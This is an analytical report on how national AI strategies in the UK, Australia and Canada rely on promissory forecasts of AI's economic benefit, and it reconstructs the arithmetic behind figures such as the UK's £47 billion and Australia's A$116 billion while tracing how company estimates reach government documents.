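# Policy built on faith in AI: how promises of future benefit shape national AI strategies, public spending and regulation

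## What national AI strategies promise, and how researchers study such promises

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims, spending and rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Most strategies fund research and computing, set up training schemes, encourage firms and public bodies to use AI, and cover some of its risks. They also promise benefits that AI has not yet brought, such as faster growth, higher wages or shorter hospital waiting lists. Governments use these promises to justify spending money, or holding back on regulation, today. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach describe these strategies as a hybrid of policy and discourse, because the same text offers a picture of the future, allocates resources and sets rules.

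Canada launched the first national AI strategy in March 2017, a C$125 million programme meant mainly to keep AI researchers in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. China's government followed in July with a much broader plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The European Commission published its strategy in 2018, hoping to compete with the United States and China while keeping to European values. *European Strategy on AI* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2020) describes how most member states then wrote their own. A July 2021 article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, counted at least 22 countries with a strategy by 2018. By August 2026, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) listed 30 countries alphabetically from Argentina to Indonesia alone, as well as regional strategies such as the African Union's.

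National AI strategies tend to share the same aims, which are to attract AI businesses, train more specialists and get the public sector to use AI. So many governments want to lead that one study codes "becoming an AI leader" and becoming a regional leader as separate aims. The scope has also grown, at least in Canada, whose 2026 strategy aims to get the whole country to use AI. *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, offers one reason for the spread of these strategies. Its editors argue that national policies have mostly reinforced the notion that AI deserves government strategies and spending, so each new strategy makes the next one look more necessary.

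### Promises, forecasts, targets and plans

A promissory claim is a statement about a future benefit or danger of AI that someone uses to justify a decision now. It differs from a forecast, a target and a plan, but a single document usually contains all four. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote at ministers' request, includes clear examples of each.

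Clifford forecasts that the computing power used to train the most advanced models, which grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024, will probably grow at a similar rate to 2029, when the forecast can be checked. He sets a target, which the government will either hit or miss, when he asks it to expand the AI Research Resource, a pool of public computers for AI researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. A plan consists of steps with someone responsible for them, such as building the first "AI Growth Zone", an area with faster planning approval and better access to power for data centres, at Culham in Oxfordshire. Clifford's statement that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030 is worded as a forecast, but it is a promissory claim because he uses it to support the recommendations that immediately follow, three things the government should do "to capture the benefits".

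The same sentence can be a forecast in an economist's paper and a promissory claim in a minister's speech. The promissory claim can go wrong in more ways. Its number may be mistaken, or the number may be sound but give no support to the decision, because the benefit would have arrived anyway or because the policy does little to bring it about. If the money has been spent by the time a claim turns out to be false, the claim may already have done everything its makers wanted.

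Predictions of danger can work in the same way. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos, one from people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, one from an investor who wants it developed without restraint, and one from researchers who stress present harms. They argue that all three contain assumptions about the future that narrow the range of policies a government will consider.

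### What critics mean by "faith"

Critics of national AI strategies often use religious language. An article in The Conversation described "an almost religious zeal" among governments and called the AI ambassador proposed in Ireland's 2021 strategy a high priest. That strategy repeated a claim that AI could double Irish economic growth by 2035, with no explanation of how this would happen or whose growth it would be. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Magnifica Technologia* calls Canada's 2026 strategy "a declaration of belief". *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, in Tech Policy Press, criticizes the European Commission for having "uncritically accepted" AI as useful.

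Critics sometimes object only that a government has committed itself ahead of the evidence. That is a weak objection by itself, since governments do the same when they build a railway or fund a vaccine, and nobody in 2025 could have had evidence about the economy of 2035. In the UK government's Action Plan, Clifford concedes that no one can be certain what AI will look like in a decade. He calls the investment an "asymmetric bet" because he judges the risks of preparing too little to be much larger than those of preparing too much. His odds can be disputed, but he is arguing from uncertainty, which someone acting on faith would not need to do.

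The more serious charge is that evidence does not change the commitment. A paper from Chatham House (2023), a London institute for international affairs, draws on a review of national strategies to warn that any assumption, even a reasonable one, can become "harmful dogma" if the people who hold it will not hear challenges to it. Its author does not object to governments taking AI's potential seriously.

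The same standard applies to critics. The 2021 article in The Conversation concluded that AI made little business sense for most firms, partly because a US Census Bureau survey found that only 2.9% of them used machine learning in 2018. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a study by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, reports that about 34% of UK businesses and 36% of US businesses were using AI by mid-2025. The surveys used different questions, but the old figure is no longer useful as evidence. The newer figures measure adoption rather than benefit, so they do not show that the promised growth is coming.

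### One sentence taken apart: £47 billion a year

The UK government published Clifford's Plan on 13 January 2025. Its press release for the launch, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". The government said these gains could be worth up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. The £47 billion figure does not appear in the Plan, whose headline number is the £400 billion, or in the government's formal response to it.

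The estimate comes from a box by the economist Marina M. Tavares in the chapter "Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth" of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2024). Tavares used a model of the UK economy, chosen because the country is highly exposed to AI and has data on what households own. In one scenario, AI mostly helps people whose jobs it complements, and output ends up almost 10% higher. In the other, it also raises productivity in general, and output ends up 16% higher. Most of the gain comes in the first decade. Tavares also gives a range of 0.9 to 1.5% a year. Spread over ten years, "almost 10%" is a little over 0.9% a year and 16% is about 1.5%, so the ends of the range appear to be the two scenarios. The press release used only the upper figure.

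Officials did not show how they calculated the £47 billion, but simple arithmetic comes close to it. The UK economy produces a little under £3 trillion a year; 16% of that is roughly £470 billion, and a tenth of that is £47 billion. If they calculated it this way, the figure is the average amount AI would add to annual output each year, on top of the increases of earlier years. By the tenth year the UK would be producing some £470 billion a year more than without AI, a far bigger promise than a flat £47 billion a year. The same arithmetic gives about £28 billion for the less favourable scenario.

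Economists distinguish labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, from multifactor productivity (the IMF calls it "total factor productivity"), which is output relative to labour and capital together. In Tavares's more favourable scenario, multifactor productivity rises by almost 4% in all. Much of the rest of the 16% rise in labour productivity comes from capital deepening, meaning more machines, buildings and software for each worker, which require investment. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise the UK's multifactor productivity by 0.1 to 0.5% a year. That range should be compared with Tavares's 4% over about a decade, or 0.4% a year, and not with the 1.5% annual rise in labour productivity. The main difficulty is that estimates vary widely between studies, from under 1% to 35% over ten years according to Bellon and colleagues.

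The press release left out a finding in Tavares's box about how the income gains are distributed. Incomes rise for everyone in the model, but by 2% for low earners and almost 14% for high earners, so inequality grows. The government introduced the estimate by saying that backing AI could put "more money in the pockets of working people".

The 1.5% figure was already in circulation when ministers commissioned the Plan, as ITPro's *UK government launches AI 'action plan' to drive national adoption* reports, so it came before Clifford's analysis. In July 2024 the IMF also published its regular review of the British economy, *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024). Its staff put the country's long-term potential growth at 1.3% a year. They listed AI adoption, citing Tavares's box, among the things that might push growth above their forecast, and noted "high uncertainty" about its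 effect on productivity. An extra 1.5 points would have more than doubled the growth rate they thought the economy could sustain.

The press release also changed the condition attached to the estimate. In Tavares's model, the difference between 0.9 and 1.5 depends on how the technology behaves, but in the press release the gain depends on how wholeheartedly the country embraces it. This has some basis, since firms gain nothing from tools they leave unused, and Tavares credits Britain's high range to its infrastructure, skills and regulation. But a government can act on a lack of enthusiasm and cannot act on the nature of AI, so the estimate now reads as the reward for a policy. The wording also makes the estimate harder to refute. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes promises set so far ahead that nobody can check them in the present. The £47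 billion is easier to check because it has a size and a period, but if the gains fall short in 2035, a defender can always reply that Britain did not embrace AI fully enough.

The sentence supported the Plan's 50 recommendations, from Growth Zones to a new unit for backing British AI companies. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government agreed to nearly all of them outright. The exceptions include copyright reform, on which it opened a consultation. Tavares did not model any of these measures. Her figure estimates what AI might be worth to the UK, but a minister deciding whether to adopt the Plan would need to know how much of that depends on the Plan. It is possible to model the effects of policy. Bellon and colleagues, for example, estimate that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills would together increase the output gains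 from AI by two thirds.

### Expectations, imaginaries and performativity

Sociologists have studied promises like this for over thirty years, mostly in other technologies. Researchers in this field, called the sociology of expectations, study how statements about a technology's future affect what people fund, build and permit today. In 1993 Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described a cycle in which promises turn into requirements. Researchers or firms promise something to win support. Once enough people accept the promise, it goes onto a shared agenda, and funders and laboratories translate it into budgets, specifications and deadlines. Those who work on the technology must then meet the specifications, and their partial results become the basis for new promises.

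Hydrogen cars went through most of this cycle. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for research so that a child born then might have a pollution-free hydrogen car as a first car. The US Department of Energy turned this promise into engineering targets, including a range of 300 miles on a tank. In 2009 Steven Chu, the next administration's energy secretary, tried to cut most of the funding for hydrogen vehicles, but Congress restored much of it. Sociologists use the term lock-in for cases like this, where money and commitments already made become reasons to continue. Around 2019, when children born in 2003 reached driving age, there were few hydrogen cars on American roads, and nearly all of them were in California.

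The UK's Action Plan shows, on a small scale, how a promise becomes a requirement. Clifford expects the computing needs of AI to grow fourfold a year, and concludes that public computing must grow at least twentyfold by 2030 merely to "run to stand still". The government accepted this target, with a delivery period running to 2031, and the target will remain even if needs grow more slowly.

A claim is performative when it helps to bring about what it describes. Mads Borup and colleagues made this a central theme in a 2006 survey of the field, and Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, sums up their point that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Hydrogen shows that this process can fail even with a president's support. When a promise does seem to come true, it is hard to establish that the promise helped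 to cause the result. On the day of the Plan's launch, the UK government announced £14 billion of investment by three technology companies "following" the Plan. The companies must have decided to invest before that day. They may have known what was coming and been swayed by it, or they may have been building data centres in Britain regardless.

A sociotechnical imaginary is the larger vision behind individual claims. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American policymakers saw the state's role as containing a dangerous technology, while Korean policymakers saw nuclear power as a means of national development, and the two governments treated similar reactors very differently. Barkett quotes their definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed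 visions of desirable futures". In other words, many people share the vision, institutions keep it in place, and officials act it out in speeches, budgets and laws. Barkett stresses that a settled imaginary makes one possible future look like the natural one, so people stop considering alternatives even though no one has argued against them.

These tools are limited because, as *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review, explains, policy texts are better evidence of what a government intended than of what it did or what resulted. A scholar can show that a strategy makes AI seem inevitable without knowing whether it changed any budget.

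Researchers can therefore ask what any promise about AI does at each step, from the economist's model to the press release, the budget and the law, and how they could tell. In the British case, the £47 billion figure cannot have shaped the 50 recommendations through the Plan's own reasoning, because Clifford did not use it there. The IMF estimate behind the figure did help ministers present the project, both at the start and at the launch. It is harder to find out whether the estimate affected spending. Evidence that it did would include decisions that changed when the estimate changed and officials who refused funding until they had such a figure, while similar projects that went ahead without one would suggest that it was not needed. Most of that evidence is in budgets, audits and evaluations.

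## How a forecast of AI's economic benefit is calculated

The UK government did not show how it arrived at its forecast of £47 billion a year, but Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic reform, published every step behind its own figure. The Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), dated 10 December, estimates that AI will likely raise multifactor productivity by more than 2.3% over ten years. That would raise labour productivity by about 4.3% and add A$116 billion to GDP. The A$116 billion figure had already appeared in the Commission's August draft, which InnovationAus covered in *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn*.

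The Commission's figure is the amount by which Australia's annual output would be higher once the whole gain had arrived. It equals 4.3% of a single year's GDP, or about A$4,400 a person. It is not a ten-year total, although the Commission's description of it as extra GDP "over the next decade" makes it sound like one. The scenario behind the British figure of £47 billion had labour productivity 16% higher, nearly four times the Australian gain.

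### From 20% of tasks to A$116 billion

The Commission made a task-based estimate, which multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the gain expected in that work. The justification is a result known as Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten. If one part of an economy becomes slightly more efficient, productivity in the whole economy rises by that part's share of output times its efficiency gain. A 10% cost saving in an industry that makes up a twentieth of the economy therefore adds 0.5%. The Commission's version takes four lines:

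- 20% of tasks exposed to AI × 70% of those tasks where AI pays for itself = 14% of economic activity
- 14% of activity × a 16.4% gain = 2.3% higher multifactor productivity
- 2.3% ÷ 0.53 = 4.3% higher labour productivity
- 4.3% × A$2.67 trillion of GDP = A$116 billion (before rounding the 4.3%)

The 20% comes from American data. Eloundou and colleagues, whose work many of these forecasts use, went through a US list of job tasks and judged which ones large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and related software could speed up substantially. They used GPT-4, itself an LLM, to help with these judgments. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu then weighted the exposed occupations by their share of American wages and got 20%, which the Commission applied to Australia.

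A firm will use AI for an exposed task only if the AI saves more than it costs. Svanberg and colleagues estimated this for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. They found that AI would pay for itself in 23% of exposed tasks at 2022 prices if each American firm paid for its own system. The Commission thought 23% too low for the coming decade and assumed that firms would build half of their systems themselves and buy the other half ready-made. For the custom half it used 50%, a figure that Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, had taken from Svanberg's projections by assuming that computing costs fall 22% a year. For the ready-made half it used 90%, because Svanberg had found that 88% of tasks would be worth automating if one system could serve the whole United States. Averaging the two gave the Commission a share of 70%.

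The 16.4% is based on trials in which AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Following Acemoglu, the Commission assumed a 27% saving on the 72.6% of exposed tasks that are easy for AI to learn and 7% on the rest, for an average of 21.5%. The overall saving depends on whether AI also reduces spending on equipment and buildings. If AI lets eight factory workers do the work of ten, the firm still needs the same building and machines, so it saves only wages. Since wages are 53% of Australian income, a 21.5% labour saving is then worth 11.4% overall. But if AI lets eight programmers do the work of ten, the firm also needs fewer laptops and less office space, so it saves the full 21.5%. The Commission gave the two cases equal weight to get 16.4%.

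Dividing the multifactor gain by 0.53, labour's share of income, adds the gain from capital deepening and gives the total rise in output if capital grows in step with output. This nearly doubles the result. The multifactor gain alone, 2.3% of GDP, is worth about A$61 billion, and the other A$55 billion depends on extra capital that somebody has to pay for. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, points out that such investment comes out of consumption, so the multifactor figure is the better guide to how much better off people will be. Converting the labour productivity gain into GDP also assumes that Australians work as many hours as before, as the Commission states.

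The Commission has no data for either of its even splits, and they affect the result considerably. If firms built all their systems themselves and AI saved only labour, the same formula would give about A$57 billion. If they bought everything ready-made and AI always saved capital too, it would give about A$195 billion. (Both figures are this report's calculations, not the Commission's.) The Commission calls its middle course conservative, which it is compared with most other forecasts. It also calls the precise size of the effect considerably uncertain, but it gives its estimate to three digits, A$116 billion, without a range.

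### Why Acemoglu's answer is a quarter of the size

Acemoglu used the same formula and got 0.53%, multiplying the 20% share of exposed tasks by 23% and then by 11.5%. The Commission kept his first number, tripled the second and raised the third by about two fifths. Those two changes explain the whole fourfold gap, and the change to the second number accounts for most of it. Using the Commission's 70% with Acemoglu's 11.5% gives 1.6%, while using his 23% with the Commission's 16.4% gives under 0.8%.

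The table lists the inputs to both forecasts and to Aghion and Bunel's. The last row applies the Commission's final two steps to each result. This is the report's own calculation, done only to put the three forecasts on one scale, since the other two papers are about the United States.

| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% | 60% |
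| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 70% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved per task | 21.5% | 21.5% | 40% |
| Share of that saving that counts | 53.5% | 53% for half the uses, 100% for the rest | 57% |
| Multifactor productivity gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| Gain in Australian GDP (own arithmetic) | A$27 billion | A$116 billion | A$343 billion |

Acemoglu knew of the projection that gives 50% but chose not to use it. The 22% annual fall is in the cost of computing, and he argues that the cost of doing a task falls by less, because firms also have to pay for programming and data. When he let costs fall by 10% a year as a check, the profitable share rose to about 30% and the productivity gain to about 0.9%. He also concedes that his own 23% is weak because it applies a figure for computer vision to every kind of AI, and the Commission makes the same objection. An LLM can help one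 worker with many tasks, which spreads its cost. The Commission's example is a chatbot subscription that costs about A$40 a month, while a 1% rise in an average Australian worker's productivity is worth A$150 a month. The subscription would pay for itself with a rise of under 0.3%, although this leaves out the cost of training staff and checking the output.

Aghion and Bunel differ from Acemoglu mainly on exposure. Their 60% figure comes from a study of which human abilities AI can match, whereas Acemoglu's comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who studied which tasks AI can speed up. The Commission used Aghion and Bunel's 50% figure for profitability but not their 60% figure for exposure. If it had used both, its forecast would have been three times as large.

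Acemoglu estimated an average gain of 27% from using AI on a task, and Aghion and Bunel estimated 40%, although both estimates draw on the same three studies. Noy and Zhang gave white-collar workers writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server, and those with an AI coding assistant finished 55.8% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed customer service agents at a company, where an AI tool made agents 14% faster on average. Acemoglu left out the programmers, because the assistant's training data included a lot of similar code, and averaged 40% and 14%. Aghion and Bunel kept the programmers and used about 25% for the customer service agents, whose gains had grown after the first month. Both choices are defensible, and they make Aghion and Bunel's forecast about 50% larger than Acemoglu's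 before any differences in their assumptions about the rest of the economy.

Acemoglu calls a task hard when success depends on context and is difficult to measure, as in diagnosing a patient or advising a client. No trial had measured what AI saves on such work, so he used half of the 14% from customer service, and he calls this part of the exercise speculative. The Commission adopted the resulting 21.5% as reasonable but conservative, noting that most trials used older models.

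### The other estimates on the Commission's list

The Commission compared its result with seven forecasts. Besides the two above, these were by Bergeaud (for the European Union), Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, Chui and colleagues at McKinsey, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), and Misch and colleagues at the IMF. Where an author gave an annual rate, the Commission multiplied it by ten.

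| Forecast | Place | Gain over ten years | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.53% | none | 4.6% of activity × 11.5% |
| Misch and colleagues | European Union | 1.1%, within five years | none | Task-based |
| Bergeaud | European Union | 2.9% | 1.3–4.5% | 17.2% of activity × 16.8% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Canada | 5.7% | 2.3–7.5% | 19% of activity × 30% |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% | 30% of activity × 22.8% |
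| Chui and colleagues | United States | 3–7% (labour productivity) | as given | Adds up benefits of industry uses |
| Briggs and Kodnani | United States | 15% (labour productivity) | 3–30% | Labour savings, plus gains for workers who keep or change jobs |

The two labour productivity forecasts are not directly comparable with the others, which measure multifactor productivity. The Commission estimates that a multifactor gain is between half and two thirds of the labour productivity gain, so Goldman Sachs's 15% would correspond to a multifactor gain of roughly 7.5 to 10%.

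From this list the Commission concluded that a gain above 2.3% was likely, since nearly every forecast except Acemoglu's was higher. It also had to set aside Misch's 1.1%, arguing that Misch used the 23% too. The agreement among the remaining forecasts is weaker support than it seems, because five of the seven use the same formula and share many of their inputs. A mistake in the formula would affect all five. Aghion and Bunel's own range, from 0.7 to 12.4%, comes entirely from choosing lower or higher published values for the same four factors.

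The forecast also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a summary of Filippucci's work, gives three scenarios for the speed of adoption. Across them, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan, where finance and information technology are a smaller part of the economy. The Commission's 4.3% over ten years, or about 0.4% a year, is close to the slowest scenario for the United States and the United Kingdom.

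Some forecasts are not based on tasks. Aghion and Bunel also asked what would happen if AI raised growth as much as earlier technologies had. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and 3.1% a year between 1921 and 1932, when factories were electrifying. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year before the computer boom of the late 1990s and 2.2% during it. The differences, 1.3 and 0.8 points a year, give a gain of 8 to 13% over a decade. The 13% is the top of the range that the Commission quotes. In both cases, growth then fell back. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors base their forecast on past investment in software, research and data. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the notice of a talk he gave in Canada, they expect AI to add as much as 1 point a year to growth in the United States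 but only about 0.3 in Europe.

The historical method has the advantage of using gains that really happened across whole economies. But it assumes that AI belongs with two technologies that are famous because they succeeded, which is the point in question.

### PwC's $15.7 trillion

The consulting firm PwC estimated in *Sizing the Prize* (2017) that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, or 14% of GDP. It used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates the world economy with equations for the households, firms and governments of many countries. Prices in the model adjust until supply matches demand. PwC estimated how much AI would raise productivity and product quality in each industry, then ran the model with and without those changes. The forecast is the difference in GDP between the two runs.

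The method can include effects that a task-based estimate leaves out. If AI makes insurance cheaper, households in the model can spend more on other things, and workers and capital move to the industries that supply them. PwC attributes $9.1 trillion, more than half of its total, to higher consumption as AI makes products better and more personal, and the remaining $6.6 trillion to productivity.

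Estimating the consumption effect requires a figure for how much more people will buy when products improve, and in 2017 there was little experience of AI from which to derive one. Higher demand also does not create more workers, so in an economy where most people already have jobs, much of the gain must consist of new investment or of better products that count as more output. The Productivity Commission notes that official statistics tend to miss gains from better products, particularly free ones, so PwC could be wrong about GDP even if it is right that people will benefit.

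Some evidence suggests that firms that invest more in AI grow faster, mainly by bringing out new products. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews work by Babina and colleagues, who measured this investment by the skills of firms' employees and found that larger firms gained most. But a firm can grow by taking customers from a rival, in which case the economy gains less than the firm does.

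PwC's figure is also harder to examine than the Commission's. Anyone who doubts the 70% in the Commission's sum can change it and redo the sum on a calculator, but changing an assumption about consumers in PwC's model means running the model again.

### AI has become cheaper faster than the Commission assumed

The Commission's 50% is based on a 22% annual fall in computing costs, which adds up to about a twelvefold fall in ten years. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measure the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They find that this cost has been falling about thirteenfold every year, roughly as much as the Commission's source expected computing costs to fall in ten. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level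 science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents.

The 22% rate is for hardware, while the thirteenfold fall also reflects better models. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They also find that the fall slows to under fivefold a year two years after a model first reaches a given level.

Zhu (2026) finds a slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, using a price index built from 21,024 list prices and adjusted for how capable each model was. The price per token (the small chunk of text by which companies charge) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 59%. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, which is closer to what a firm cares about,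 since a better model may use more tokens to do the job. However, his data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's trend, and he says they cannot test that trend.

Both sets of prices suggest that the Commission was cautious about costs, though Zhu's range still includes its 22%. The correction is limited because at most 100% of the exposed tasks can be profitable. If all of them were, the Commission's formula would give 3.3%, or about A$165 billion. The same change matters far more for Acemoglu, whose formula would give 2.3%, the Commission's original result, with his other numbers unchanged. His low forecast therefore depends on the costs that do not fall with the price of computing, such as adapting a firm's data and procedures.

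The exposure figure may be out of date as well. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings when GPT-4 was new, and Acemoglu left out their broadest measure because he thought it too speculative for the near future. Exposure could rise above 20%, and a rise to 40% would double any of these forecasts.

### Faster tasks and a bigger economy

Newer trials have found larger gains than the ones Acemoglu used. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a professional task, with either one of 13 AI models or no AI. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute. Base pay was fixed, so this means they worked much faster. Each year of model progress cut the time by a further 8%. Merali projected that trend to the middle of the coming decade, which gave a productivity boost of 175%. Putting that figure into Acemoglu's formula gave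 a result of about 20%, nearly forty times Acemoglu's.

Part of the jump comes from how Merali filled in the formula. He assumed that AI would pay for itself in every exposed task, which removed the 23% from the calculation. He also entered the 175% where the formula calls for a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per minute saves about 64% of the time, and with 64% the formula gives roughly 7% (own arithmetic). This is still inexact, because Hulten's theorem holds for small changes and this one is large. But 7% is thirteen times Acemoglu's figure, so better models and lower costs do raise the estimate substantially.

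Merali's results varied by task, which affects how far they can be generalised. On analysis and writing tasks, AI added $1.58 a minute to total earnings, including bonuses. On tasks with several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added $0.34, which could have been chance. Merali cautions that participants had a plain chatbot without the tools of current AI agents, so the second number is probably too low for today's systems. The finding that people made the strongest models' work worse may last longer. Working alone, those models scored above 6 out of 7 on the analytical tasks, but people using them scored about 4.3, the same as people using weak models.

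Gains on a task can also get lost before they reach the economy because each task is only part of a job. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer still takes two days to agree it with the other side, the client gets the contract little sooner. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites a 2019 growth model in which automation speeds up growth only until the work that machines cannot do becomes the bottleneck. However, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows mathematically that even if every firm has to combine its inputs in fixed proportions, an economy of firms with AI of varying quality can shift between those inputs more freely than a single firm can.

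Workers may also keep the time they save. The Commission notes that people can take a saved hour as leisure, spend it on other tasks, or use it to do the same work better, and that the firm can cut its costs. Its supporting evidence includes a 2024 US survey, which suggested that AI was already saving 1.4% of working hours. Acemoglu's assumptions imply a saving of about 1% of labour costs in ten years, so if those hours had all become output, his forecast would have been too low almost as soon as he made it. But the survey measured only time, and a GDP forecast requires an estimate of output. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings and hours, but a firm can gain even if its workers' pay and hours stay the same.

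The economic gains from AI may take a long time to arrive. Factories got little from electricity for about thirty years because they kept their machines arranged around a single central shaft, as they had with water power. Owners could lay out a factory to suit the work only once each machine had its own motor. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning took over from older approaches to AI, and so expect the gains in the next few years. If the count starts with ChatGPT in 2022, most of the gains would fall outside any of these ten-year forecasts. Acemoglu cites research that found a delay of at least twenty years before digital technologies raised productivity. He says he left this delay out of his calculation, which is one reason he regards even his own estimate as an upper bound.

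Other omissions make the estimate too low. A task-based estimate covers only existing work, so it leaves out new products and occupations. It also leaves out AI's effect on research, which could raise growth permanently, whereas cheaper tasks raise it only once. Acemoglu excluded scientific breakthroughs because he did not expect large ones within ten years. AI's progress in research since 2024 makes his view of the science look much too cautious, although a discovery can take many years to reach the products counted in GDP.

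Even a correct GDP forecast can mislead about welfare. Acemoglu gives the example of social media, which users in one study would pay to keep but would also pay to have everyone around them give up. If AI led to more businesses like this, more cyberattacks and more spending on defence against those attacks, he estimates that it could add 2% to GDP while leaving people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption, though he calls the calculation very speculative. None of the forecasts in the Commission's list subtracts anything for such harms.

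### No term for regulation

The Productivity Commission recommended that the Australian government make AI-specific laws only as a last resort, and it advised against an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails, which are legally binding safety duties for high-risk uses. The same report contains the A$116 billion forecast, and an InnovationAus headline linked the two. The Commission's equations have no term for regulation. They include only the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share where using AI is profitable, the savings on each task, and the shares of income that go to labour and capital.

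The Commission acknowledges that it could not directly estimate the effects of AI reforms, and offers the A$116 billion as a benchmark. It did try to estimate the benefits of its proposals on data, and got about A$13 billion a year, a ninth of the AI figure. So the A$116 billion, like the £47 billion, is an estimate of the value of AI, not of the policies it accompanies.

Regulation could enter the formula through the 70%. Rules that make AI more expensive to use would make some profitable tasks unprofitable, and each percentage point lost would take about A$1.7 billion off the total. If guardrails put firms off a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise use AI for, the loss would be about A$12 billion a year by the end of the decade (again own arithmetic), to be weighed against whatever harm the guardrails prevented. But the tenth is invented for the example, and the effect could go the other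 way, since the Commission argues that public trust and legal certainty help firms to adopt AI. Economists can attempt such an estimate, as IMF staff did for British regulation, but the Commission's formula doesn't include one, so it gives A$116 billion with or without guardrails.

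## How company forecasts end up in government documents

Australia's Productivity Commission produced its A$116 billion forecast itself. Other governments use outside forecasts, sometimes from companies that sell AI or advice on using it.

A company's forecast can reach an official document by several routes. The company can pay a consulting firm for a study and publish the headline figure for officials to use. Ministers can convene a task force of outside experts, appoint an adviser who keeps a post in a company, or ask someone from industry to write a review, as the British government did with Clifford. A political leader can also repeat in a speech what chief executives have been saying in public. These routes are acceptable in principle, because the people who build and sell AI know things about it that civil servants do not. But the final document tends to omit who made the forecast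 and what it assumed.

### Microsoft's $187 billion

In June 2024 Microsoft published a study by the consulting firm Accenture of what generative AI could do for Canada. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Generative AI could add $187 billion to Canada's economy by 2030* (2024), the $187 billion consisted of up to $180 billion a year in productivity gains and $7 billion from new AI products and services. Chris Barry, the president of Microsoft Canada, told the broadcaster that AI could assist with or take over about 30% of work, and that the study was based on a 40% adoption rate for that work. Labour productivity would rise by about 8%.

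Two years later the number appeared in the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which the government released on 4 June 2026 according to The Walrus' *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026). Officials wrote that "some estimates for generative AI alone add $187 billion annually" to the economy by 2030. They named neither Microsoft nor Accenture, and the strategy has no reference list, but the amount, year and technology all match, so there is little doubt where the figure came from. The phrase "some estimates" also makes one study sound like several.

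How the number got there is unknown. The government received more than 11,000 submissions in its consultation and took advice from a task force of 28 experts, but it does not say whether any of them supplied the figure. A civil servant may have found it online.

Officials did name sources elsewhere in the strategy. They credited Statistics Canada for the finding that 12% of businesses used AI, and KPMG and the University of Melbourne for a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI. But they gave no source for the forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1% a year. They supported the forecast that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 only with the words "analysis suggests". That forecast helps to justify a large expansion of data centres.

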